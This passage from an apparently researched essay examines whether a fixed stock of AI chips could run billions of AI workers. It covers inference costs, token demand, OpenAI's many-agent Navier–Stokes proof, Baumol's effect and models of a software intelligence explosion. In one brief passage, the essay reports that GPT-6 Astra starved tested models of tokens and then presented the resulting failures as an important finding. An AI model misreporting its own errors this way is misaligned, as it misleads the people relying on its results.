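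Greenblatt expects each model to scale about as well as a person up to some task length, after which extra tokens help less and less. Beyond that length, in work that is easy to check, such as proving theorems, eight times the compute might only double the length of task a model can do. That would quadruple w and cut N for such work to a quarter. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks at a constant fraction of human cost, with exceptions such as the advances behind gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The charts in the post illustrate the idea with invented data and are not evidence for it.

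Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reached a less favorable conclusion in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). Ord estimates that the number of tokens leading models generate per task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years. The length of the tasks grew from a few seconds of human time to a few hours, or a few thousandfold. These figures imply that w rose roughly 30-fold, though they start with GPT-2, which answered without reasoning first.

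Ord also used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, the same as a human engineer's hourly cost, on two-hour tasks. If its price per token was constant, w was about nine times as high on the longer tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could complete with a 50% success rate. Ord warns that METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, so the true costs could be several times lower.

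Another reason the calculation probably overstates costs is that it divides the per-task spending limit in METR's chart by two hours. To reach a two-hour time horizon, a model must also solve some tasks of four hours or more, so the limit has to be high enough for those. In METR's data on individual runs, GPT-5's median cost for the one- to two-hour tasks it completed was only about $1.29. Across successive models, successful runs near the time horizon have cost around 3% as much as human labor, with no upward trend. Successful runs may be cheaper than typical ones, but the trend is also flat with failures included. For software tasks, the evidence favors Greenblatt's view that token use has risen mainly because the tasks are larger.

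### Ord's argument about the number of copies

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argues that fewer copies of a new model can run on the day it is ready if developers improve models by having them use more inference instead of more training. If a new model needs 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can run it on only 1% as many tasks. The first human-level systems might then cost more than the people they could replace, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them before they spread.

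Training a model more also reduces the number of copies that can run, but by less than using more inference per task. By Ord's rule of thumb, a hundredfold increase in inference improves a model about as much as a 25-fold increase in training compute. Developers normally divide extra training compute equally between a larger model and more text, so the model would have about five times as many parameters. A fixed stock of chips could then run about a fifth as many copies, rather than a hundredth with more inference, but the training run would take 25 times as long on the same chips.

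Ord expects developers to depend increasingly on inference. In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Ord compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord concludes that such increases in training will soon be impractical, so most further gains from reinforcement learning will require far more reasoning tokens per task.

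In a February 2026 reply for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer outputs productively, but doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, and the slopes are estimated from only a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study, at much smaller scales than o1's, each tenfold increase in compute raised scores more than twice as much with a newer method as with a common older one.

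Denain's main objection is that the cost of inference at a given level of ability falls quickly. If a job costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the cost to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Part of the fall comes from models that reason more concisely. In the earlier FrontierMath example, the output needed for the same score fell from 43 million tokens to 5 million.

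Each token of the newer model cost more, so N rose by less than it would have from this drop in tokens alone. If prices reflect chip time, w fell to about an eighth and τ to about a third, so N roughly tripled. Newer chips may account for part of that gain.

The faster software improves, the sooner a fixed stock of chips could make up for a hundredfold increase in inference per task. At Denain's rate of 5 to 10 times a year, which includes better hardware, the number of workers would return to its former level in two to three years. If software alone improved threefold a year, it would take a little over four years. At 1.25-fold a year, the rate to which progress slowed in the earlier example of a freeze in computing power, it would take about 20 years.

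New tasks can use up these savings. By the time an AI can do last year's hardest work cheaply, its users may want a newer model that does harder work at a high price. In the MIT price study, the cost of running whichever model scored highest rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Ord's and Denain's arguments can therefore both be right, because Ord's applies to the newest abilities and Denain's to older ones. A fixed stock of chips might run ever more workers at the level of 2026 models, but never very many at the level of the newest models. Operators who move chips to the new tasks presumably value those tasks more, and they could still choose to run the larger number of workers on the old ones.

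Ord has also described the main claim as a limited one, that adding compute will speed up AI progress less than it used to. Ord expects little effect on progress if a further hundredfold increase in inference is enough, but a thousandfold or millionfold increase would be a larger problem.

### Demand against supply

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens, at a fixed price and model size, was growing about tenfold a year. Supply was growing 3.4-fold a year as companies installed more and better chips. Nobody measures demand directly, so Epoch AI used several imperfect proxies.

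| Proxy | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed by Google | 1.2 billion a second, growing about tenfold a year | Many are probably for short search summaries |
| Tokens processed by all providers, as estimated by Exponential View | 5 billion a second, growing about tenfold a year | The sizes of the models are unknown |
| Apple's limit of $300 a day for some engineers | 5 to 25 million output tokens a day each, depending on the model | The limit is a maximum, and engineers may spend less |
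| Meta's 60 trillion tokens in one month | About 1 million output tokens a day per employee | Meta encouraged heavy use |

About 14 million software engineers use AI every day. If they all used it as heavily as employees at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The Blackwell racks in Epoch AI's supply estimate could produce that many for short requests, but only 500 million a second when each request has 128,000 tokens of input. The lower figure doesn't account for caching, so it overstates the shortage for coding agents.

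Company policy had also inflated token use. Meta counted AI use in performance reviews, and Amazon ranked employees by the tokens they used, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). Employees called running up their token use "tokenmaxxing". Some of the tokens counted by these measures probably produced nothing useful.

Later figures show slower growth than tenfold. According to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), the company's monthly total rose about 50-fold, from 9.7 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 480 trillion in 2025, and then about sevenfold, to 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. Customers who connect their own software directly to Google's models used 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). A year later they used nearly 32 billion, about 4.5 times as many, according to *Gemini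 app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

These totals count only the tokens that Google served, and a company with too few chips cannot serve all that its customers want. Slower growth could therefore mean weaker demand or tighter supply. Either way, demand could easily outgrow a fixed stock. If each year software gains tripled the stock's output and demand rose 4.5-fold, the ratio of demand to supply would grow by half annually until higher prices reduced demand.

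### Who gets the chip time

Providers can ration chip time through prices or usage limits. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has lowered its quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to use its models at other times. Rijo reports that in October 2026 Google removed the two stronger Gemini models from free accounts, leaving only Flash-Lite. Google gave no reason, so it may have been trying to sell subscriptions rather than responding to a shortage.

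Customers have also set limits. Landymore cites research that found the heaviest-spending businesses paid around $7,500 per employee per month for AI, and describes one employee elsewhere who used over $150,000 worth in a month. Uber capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month after an executive said the productivity gains were unclear. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) also reports caps at Meta and AT&T, and *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (Moore, 2026) reports new limits at Microsoft.

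*AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) reports that Apple cut some engineers' daily allowance from $300 to $200 in October. This alone would lower the top of Epoch AI's range for engineers' demand from 4 billion tokens a second to about 2.7 billion. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) describes a leaked memo under which Accenture pays centrally for $29 of Claude per person per month and charges the rest to project budgets. Accenture denies that this is a firm limit.

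Such limits could increase the number of AI workers on a fixed stock. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reports that costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity. If many of the extra tokens added little, cutting them lowers w with almost no loss of output. Blake reports that AT&T also reduced the cost of advanced AI tasks by up to 56% by sending some to cheaper models.

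Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. The 41% fall in the average price that American businesses paid per token doesn't rule out a shortage, since some of the fall may come from businesses switching to smaller models. The hourly rent for a given chip would be a better sign of scarcity.

If scarcity did raise that rent, chip time would go to the highest bidders. Ord noted in early 2025 that users with more money could now buy better answers, because OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version of its model that used the most inference. The highest bidders may also have the work with the highest w. Suppose a stock of chips that produces a billion tokens a second supports 10 million workers at 100 tokens a second each. If research laboratories outbid other customers for half of the chips and use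 1,000 tokens a second per worker on hard problems, the number of workers falls to 5.5 million, with 5 million on the old work and half a million on research.

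## Whether more copies can replace better models

If training runs stop growing, a fixed stock of chips can still run more AI workers each year, but the added workers will be little more capable than the earlier ones. Copies of a weaker model can replace a better model only if enough of them can do everything it does in about the same time, and the chips can run that many. This depends mainly on whether a task can be split into parts and whether anyone can recognize a right answer.

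### Epoch AI's production function

Epoch AI relates the two kinds of computing power in one equation:

output ∝ I × T^c

In the equation, I is the compute used to run the model and T is the compute used to train it. The equation follows from two assumptions. The first is that running twice as many copies of a model doubles the output. The second is that a developer who divides T by any factor x can keep output the same by multiplying I by x^c. Setting x equal to T shows that any combination of I and T produces the same output as one unit of training compute and I × T^c units of inference compute. Since output is proportional to inference compute for a given model, it is proportional to I × T^c.

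Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. A model with a tenth of the training compute would then need ten times as much inference to match a better one. If software tripled the number of copies every year, the weaker model would match the better one in about two years.

Epoch AI notes that the trade between training and inference usually works over only a few orders of magnitude. The equation also measures the amount of one kind of output, such as lines of code of a certain quality. It gives even the weakest model some output, so it applies only to work that the model can already do, even if inefficiently. Adding copies increases output proportionally but adds no new abilities, so a model that cannot do the work at all still produces nothing when the number of copies doubles.

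### Work that divides

Translating a thousand separate documents fits the equation well, because twice as many copies finish in half the time. A better model helps only if it costs less per page or if customers reject the weaker model's pages, since more copies of the weaker model would then only produce more rejected pages.

On engineering work with a measurable result, extra working time can partly replace a better model. In the pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, so the better model was worth about 1.8 times as much working time. But the Opus group worked its extra hours in sequence. Two people each using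 Opus for 4.4 hours at the same time might not have done as well, because later improvements to a script often build on earlier ones.

Someone also has to check the copies' work and put it together. According to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), by August 2026 AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Employees produced more, but their attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and the whole week if the agents had written twice as much.

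OpenAI has published similar figures, but they cannot be combined to calculate what its extra spending on computing bought. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, writes that a 40-fold increase in spending bought OpenAI three times the work-hours, a comparison that OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does not make. Tunguz gets the factor of 40 by comparing the median researcher's use of agents in mid-August, which OpenAI puts at more than $600 a day at public prices, with $14 in late March. The factor of three is instead the ratio of agent time to human time across the whole research organization, which was 3.1 in mid-August. Total agent time had still been below human time before June, so it more than tripled over the summer.

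OpenAI's data on human help are more useful here. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents have since become more independent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that agents completed 35% of such tasks without help in October, up from 13% in March. OpenAI's models improved over those months, which probably explains much of the change. For unaided work, this multiplies q, the usable share, by about 2.7. Using 2.7 times as many chips to run more of the March agents would have multiplied N by the same factor and produced about as many unaided successes, but also 2.7 times as many failures for people to sort out.

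### Search with a reliable check

Copies can replace a better model more directly when a problem has a reliable, cheap check. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to three problems that differ in difficulty.

| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 0.1% | p = 0 | Average solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
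| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0% | 22% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 0% | 54% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds 15 to 19 percentage points to the average success rate, but the average cannot exceed two thirds, because the model cannot solve one of the three problems. Repeated sampling (making many attempts and keeping the best) also doesn't let the chips solve more problems per hour. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average, whether those attempts go to one problem or to many. The benefit of repeated sampling is that an operator can concentrate attempts on a problem that matters.

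*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known early evidence. An open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of a set of software problems with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time, which used stronger models, solved 43%. Copies of a weaker model therefore outperformed stronger models, but automatic tests identified which attempts succeeded. When the researchers instead selected answers by majority vote or with a model trained to score them, the results stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

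An unreliable check also limits the gain. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and the check accepts all of those but also 1% of the wrong ones. Ten thousand attempts then yield 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones that look equally good. A hundred thousand attempts yield ten times as many of each, so an accepted answer is still only about 50% likely to be right.

Even a good measure of success doesn't help if the model never has the right idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to discover a new machine-learning technique. Their goal was to match the improvement from a recent human-invented method that the models had never seen. The agents could run experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of that improvement. A much larger search might have done better. OpenAI spent roughly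 a thousand times as much on a mathematics problem in September 2026.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, had been an open question for about 90 years. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid starting at rest can break down this way under a smooth outside force.

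On September 1, OpenAI started groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

One of the easier problems was the same question for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the case with no outside force in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The staff encouraged groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect each group's most useful insights, and passed these on to other groups. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.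 GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens for this problem and sent each other 2.7 million messages. They produced about 48,000 tokens for every message sent, so most of their output probably went to their own work rather than to communication. The 130 billion tokens would be about 2,300 years of full-time human thinking at the speed of thought used earlier, or 70 to 700 years of work at the rates measured for GPT-5 on software tasks.

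OpenAI executives told reporters that the effort cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). This fits public prices. Willison, a software developer and blogger, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's rates, which implies $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

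The effort needed only a small part of the world's chips. Spread over 88 hours, 130 billion tokens is about 410,000 a second. Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6 imply that producing tokens at that rate would take one GB200 rack with short inputs, or about 40 racks with inputs of 128,000 tokens. OpenAI's model may need far more computing power than Kimi, but even if it needed ten times as much, the 48,000 racks Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could run over a hundred such teams at once.

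### How much the numbers contributed

OpenAI did not report running 10,000 copies of an older model on the Navier–Stokes problem, or 100 copies of the new one, so no one can separate the effect of the number of copies from that of the model. Several facts suggest that the model mattered a great deal. OpenAI describes the new model, which began training only on August 28, as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and it switched the agents to a further-trained version during the effort. The model also solved the Euler problem with 100 agents in at most 5,000 agent-hours, while Navier–Stokes took up to 880,000.

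Running 10,000 agents clearly saved time, since a hundred agents working at the same pace would have needed a year to write 130 billion tokens. Having so many agents also let OpenAI try several versions of the problem and many approaches without knowing in advance which would work. Some agents probably repeated each other's work, so a smaller group might have succeeded with fewer tokens.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the main idea to two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions, layer upon layer, into one that breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but only with an irregular outside force, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The agents got past this obstacle, which was very hard, but they built on the approach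 the two mathematicians had developed.

Credit for the result is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used several companies' models to solve the Euler problem with a smooth force, and had a computer-checked proof by August 22. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumor about their work. Quanta reports that Buckmaster's statement appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to the pair's work, which the two had done partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before publication, and says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. It says it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It also acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside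 force.

The dispute affects how much the case shows about the value of running many agents. If OpenAI's account is complete, the agents had published mathematics, the company's own Euler result and some staff guidance. If the model had learned anything from Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, less of the success would be due to the search. Either way, the pair got close to the prize problem without 10,000 agents or OpenAI's new model. They had expert judgment about which route to take, though Buckmaster described progress as slow for most of the year.

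The case suggests that many copies of a very capable model can solve a problem quickly when researchers already have a promising approach and a computer can check the result. It provides little evidence that a larger number of weaker models, running on the same chips, would have succeeded.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. The October 2026 round used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

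The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that required judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. If a thousand copies all made the same mistake, a majority vote among them would favor the wrong conclusion.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that in November, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. An operator could address the first weakness by requiring ten attempts, but someone would still have to choose the best one. The models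 would choose poorly, because they also preferred their own output to better work by people.

In freelance work, the value of running extra copies depends heavily on whoever judges their output. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare an AI's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. The share of projects on which the best AI did at least as well rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. This increase came from newer models. Seven copies of the 2025 model could have matched it if every project had the same 2.5% chance of success on each attempt, since 1 − 0.975^7 is 16.2%. If the model could instead do one project in forty reliably and the rest not at all, seven attempts would still give 2.5%. The client would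 also have to examine seven versions of each project, of which six or seven would usually be unacceptable.

Extra copies become useful as soon as a model is good enough at such a task. Epoch AI removed the task of making a basic chart from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step, and they could use up to one copy for each chart they need.

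## From the number of AI workers to transformative impact

People who forecast the effects of AI usually call them transformative if they change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or make economic growth several times faster. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) reports that growth in the United States has stayed close to 2% a year for 150 years. Incomes double every 35 years at that rate, and would double about every seven years at 10%. A lasting rise from 2% to 3% would make people about 60% richer after 50 years than they would have been at 2%, but it would not count as transformative by either measure.

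### Four premises

Epoch AI sets out the core argument for expecting very fast growth from AI. A shortage of labor limits growth, and nobody can double the human population in a year, but companies can double the number of chips that run AI workers. If the number of chips is fixed, software has to multiply the workers instead. The argument then needs four premises:

1. Software and models keep getting more efficient on the same chips.
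2. The number of AI workers rises along with efficiency.
3. These workers can do a large share of economically valuable tasks.
4. The tasks they cannot do don't hold back total output.

The premise that efficiency will keep improving is the easiest to defend. Better training can keep making small models more capable, so efficiency would probably keep rising for years. Growth would probably be slower than the recent threefold a year, because many past gains can happen only once and laboratories may find new ones more slowly without more chips.

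More efficient chips can run more AI workers only if users don't put the gain into longer reasoning. The newest models may use much of the gain this way, but operators can still run older tasks that need less compute. The number of workers should therefore rise much more for tasks that models already do well than for the hardest new tasks.

### From 7 million workers to billions

Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI in late 2025 was 7 million AI workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 15 workers per chip. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would support about 290 million workers. If software tripled each chip's output every year, the same chips would support 2.6 billion two years later, compared with about 3.5 billion human workers worldwide. These figures count AI workers by daily output, so only a third as many would be running at any one moment.

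Epoch AI points out that 7 million workers would be too few to cause explosive growth even if they could fully replace people. That objection does not apply to 2.6 billion workers, but that figure depends on every assumption behind it, and each row of the table changes one.

| Assumption changed | Workers at first | Workers two years later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 290 million | 2.6 billion |
| 50 million chips, a rough estimate for the end of 2026 | 730 million | 6.6 billion |
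| 14 million chips running, 44% of them for inference | 90 million | 810 million |
| Half of the work is unusable | 150 million | 1.3 billion |
| Tokens per unit of work rise fourfold in two years | 290 million | 660 million |
| Efficiency rises 1.25-fold a year | 290 million | 460 million |
| Efficiency rises ninefold a year | 290 million | 24 billion |
| Low end of Epoch AI's 90% interval | 17 million | 150 million |
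| High end of Epoch AI's 90% interval | 12.5 billion | 110 billion |

Several unfavorable assumptions could hold at once: 14 million running chips, 44% of them used for inference, half of the work unusable, a fourfold rise in token use, and efficiency gains of only 1.25-fold a year. The stock would then support about 18 million AI workers after two years, fewer than 1% of the world's workforce. Today's chips could run billions of AI workers, but the evidence is too weak to expect that many.

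### What the added workers can do

These workers are copies of models that can do only some tasks. If a model cannot run a building site or judge which research result matters, a billion copies of it cannot either. Even on the Remote Labor Index, which covers only computer-based work, the best AI in July 2026 matched paid professionals on fewer than one project in six.

One reply is that businesses have barely begun to use what models can already do. For this reason, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once headed the White House Council of Economic Advisers, expects AI to raise productivity even if existing models never improve. He said this in an interview for a Chinese news outlet, reported by 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?").

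Models can also gain abilities without more chips. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli combines METR's finding that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023 with an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth and larger training runs for the rest. If training runs stopped growing and software progress continued at the same pace, the time horizon would double about every nine months, which is still a roughly 14-fold increase in three years. But software progress might slow with a fixed stock of chips, because laboratories had more chips for experiments every year when they made the earlier progress.

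The number of copies does little to support this premise, which depends mainly on whether research on a fixed stock of chips keeps producing better models.

### Baumol's effect

In 1967, the economist William Baumol described how work that is slow to improve can hold back a whole economy. Suppose a consulting firm with 100 employees needs one hour of writing and one hour of client meetings for each report. With half its staff on each task, it produces 50 reports an hour. If AI makes writing ten times as fast, the firm can move most of its writers into meetings and produce about 91 reports an hour. If AI does all the writing instantly, all 100 employees attend meetings and the firm produces 100 reports an hour.

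If a report takes an hour to write and an hour to discuss with the client, having AI do all the writing can at most double the number of reports the same people complete. Meetings then go from half of the human work to all of it. Another million AI writers would not raise output further, because every report still needs an hour with the client. In general, if people must still do a share h of the original work, output can rise at most by a factor of 1/h, or twofold if they do half of it, tenfold for a tenth and a hundredfold for a hundredth.

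The firm is an extreme case because no amount of extra writing can make up for a missing meeting. Most work allows some substitution, such as a more detailed report that needs a shorter meeting. Tadepalli gives the upper limit for this more general case as

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It is zero for the consulting firm. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli takes from an Epoch AI growth model, the limit is about sixfold when people do half of the tasks and about 370-fold when they do a tenth. Economists have not measured σ for human and AI labor in research, so the size of Baumol's effect there is very uncertain.

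History suggests that the effect is strong. Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, the American private business sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and capital) up to 2023.

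This result is a serious problem for the argument from the number of AI workers alone, because running more copies of the same model is much like improving machines on a fixed set of tasks. The 87% figure is uncertain, since Jones and Tonetti identified which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call heroic.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates without limit, but this explosion does not arrive until around 2060. The timing is sensitive to the details of the model. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper in which an explosion might become detectable only after 2100.

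*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a more favorable result under different assumptions. In its model, machines improve at the next task to be automated about as fast as at the tasks they already perform. They therefore take over new tasks quickly enough to outweigh Baumol's effect, even when tasks are poor substitutes for each other. The premise that remaining tasks won't hold back output can thus be true if AI models keep acquiring new abilities, but it is hard to defend if only their numbers grow.

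A fixed chip stock also removes one common source of explosive growth. In a simplified economy that Epoch AI modeled, AI workers manufacture more chips, which run more workers and train better models. Doubling the chips doubles training compute, so growth keeps accelerating. If the number of chips stays constant, cumulative training compute rises by the same amount each year. If output is proportional to that total and the economy starts with one year's worth of training, output grows by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second and 33% in the third. Growth faster than this would have to come from better software.

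### Slow adoption

Even useful and affordable AI takes time to affect the economy. According to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), technologies with many uses usually become more capable and cheaper first, then businesses invest in them and adopt them, and productivity visibly rises only after that.

The United States was still early in this process in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI use was growing rapidly but that most firms used it lightly or not at all. Effects on employment were small and mixed. Productivity growth had picked up, but probably for reasons that predated the spread of generative AI.

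Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3%. Including the boom in AI stocks brought the estimate to 0.6%. Spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three quarters of it went to imports. These effects come from construction and from people spending their stock gains, so they don't measure the work AI does. Furman also sees signs of higher productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large".

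If the stock of chips were fixed, much of this spending would end, since owners would only be replacing old chips. In Furman's simulation, ending the data center boom and losing the AI stock gains would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. AI workers would have to offset that reduction before growth could rise.

The case for a large productivity effect by 2026 is weak. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 as businesses started to benefit from earlier investment in AI. But CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for either working hours or how intensively firms use their capacity. Two Federal Reserve studies and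 Furman's estimates support the same conclusion.

Low productivity today does not rule out a large effect later. In the interview that 冯 reports, Furman divides companies into three groups. Perhaps 10% have learned to use AI well and become much more productive. Most have not adopted it on a large scale. Others are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use it. Furman expects annual labor productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

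Slow adoption makes it plausible that AI's impact would keep growing after the number of chips stopped increasing, but it also makes economic growth less dramatic. Suppose existing AI could eventually make the economy 50% larger. If businesses took 20 years to adopt it fully, it would add about two percentage points to annual growth, which would double the American rate. They would have to adopt it in about five years for it to add eight points and bring growth to around 10%.

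### AI research as a shorter route

AI could have a transformative effect without doing most of the economy's work. Its developers could assign AI workers to AI research, and the resulting software improvements would make those workers more numerous and more capable. Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories employed about 10,000 people in total in late 2025, so even 7 million AI workers would be a huge addition if they could do the same work.

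A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with no growth in chips or human researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a simple model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, but the easiest ideas are gone, so the next doubling takes more papers.

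| | Papers needed for each doubling | Months needed for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before. In the second row, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so the model predicts infinite progress after eight months. Physical limits would slow real progress long before then.

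Researchers summarize the same condition with a number called the returns to research, which is how many times software doubles when total research doubles. Progress accelerates if the returns are above 1. Eth and Davidson estimate the returns at 1 to 4 from the history of image recognition, language models and other software. They reduce this to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of hardware, because some past progress may have depended on more chips for experiments.

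Returns below 1 could still allow a burst of progress. In one example, AI has just automated all AI research, software becomes twice as good in the first month, and the returns are 0.7. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If all of that improvement were in efficiency, the same chips would run about 30 times as many AI workers.

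### Tadepalli's two conditions

In Eth and Davidson's calculation, faster AI and more capable AI count towards the same total, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. Tadepalli considers this unrealistic because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's October 2026 model separates the two. Efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on tasks that AI can already do, so higher efficiency acts like a larger number of AI researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. The level of AI technology, A, grows at the rate

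growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

where R is research output and δ is a constant. A value of λ below 1 means that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find faster. Efficiency rises in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do falls as A^(−μ). An explosion then requires both

λη > β  and  λμ > (1 − σ)β

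If efficiency improves quickly but capability does not, AI researchers become extremely productive at some tasks but have to wait for people to do the others, which is an example of Baumol's effect. In the opposite case, AI can do more and more tasks, but a fixed amount of AI labor is spread across them.

To test the conditions, Tadepalli converted each one into a measure of returns that must exceed 1. The efficiency returns are the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research staff, both in logarithms:

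0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

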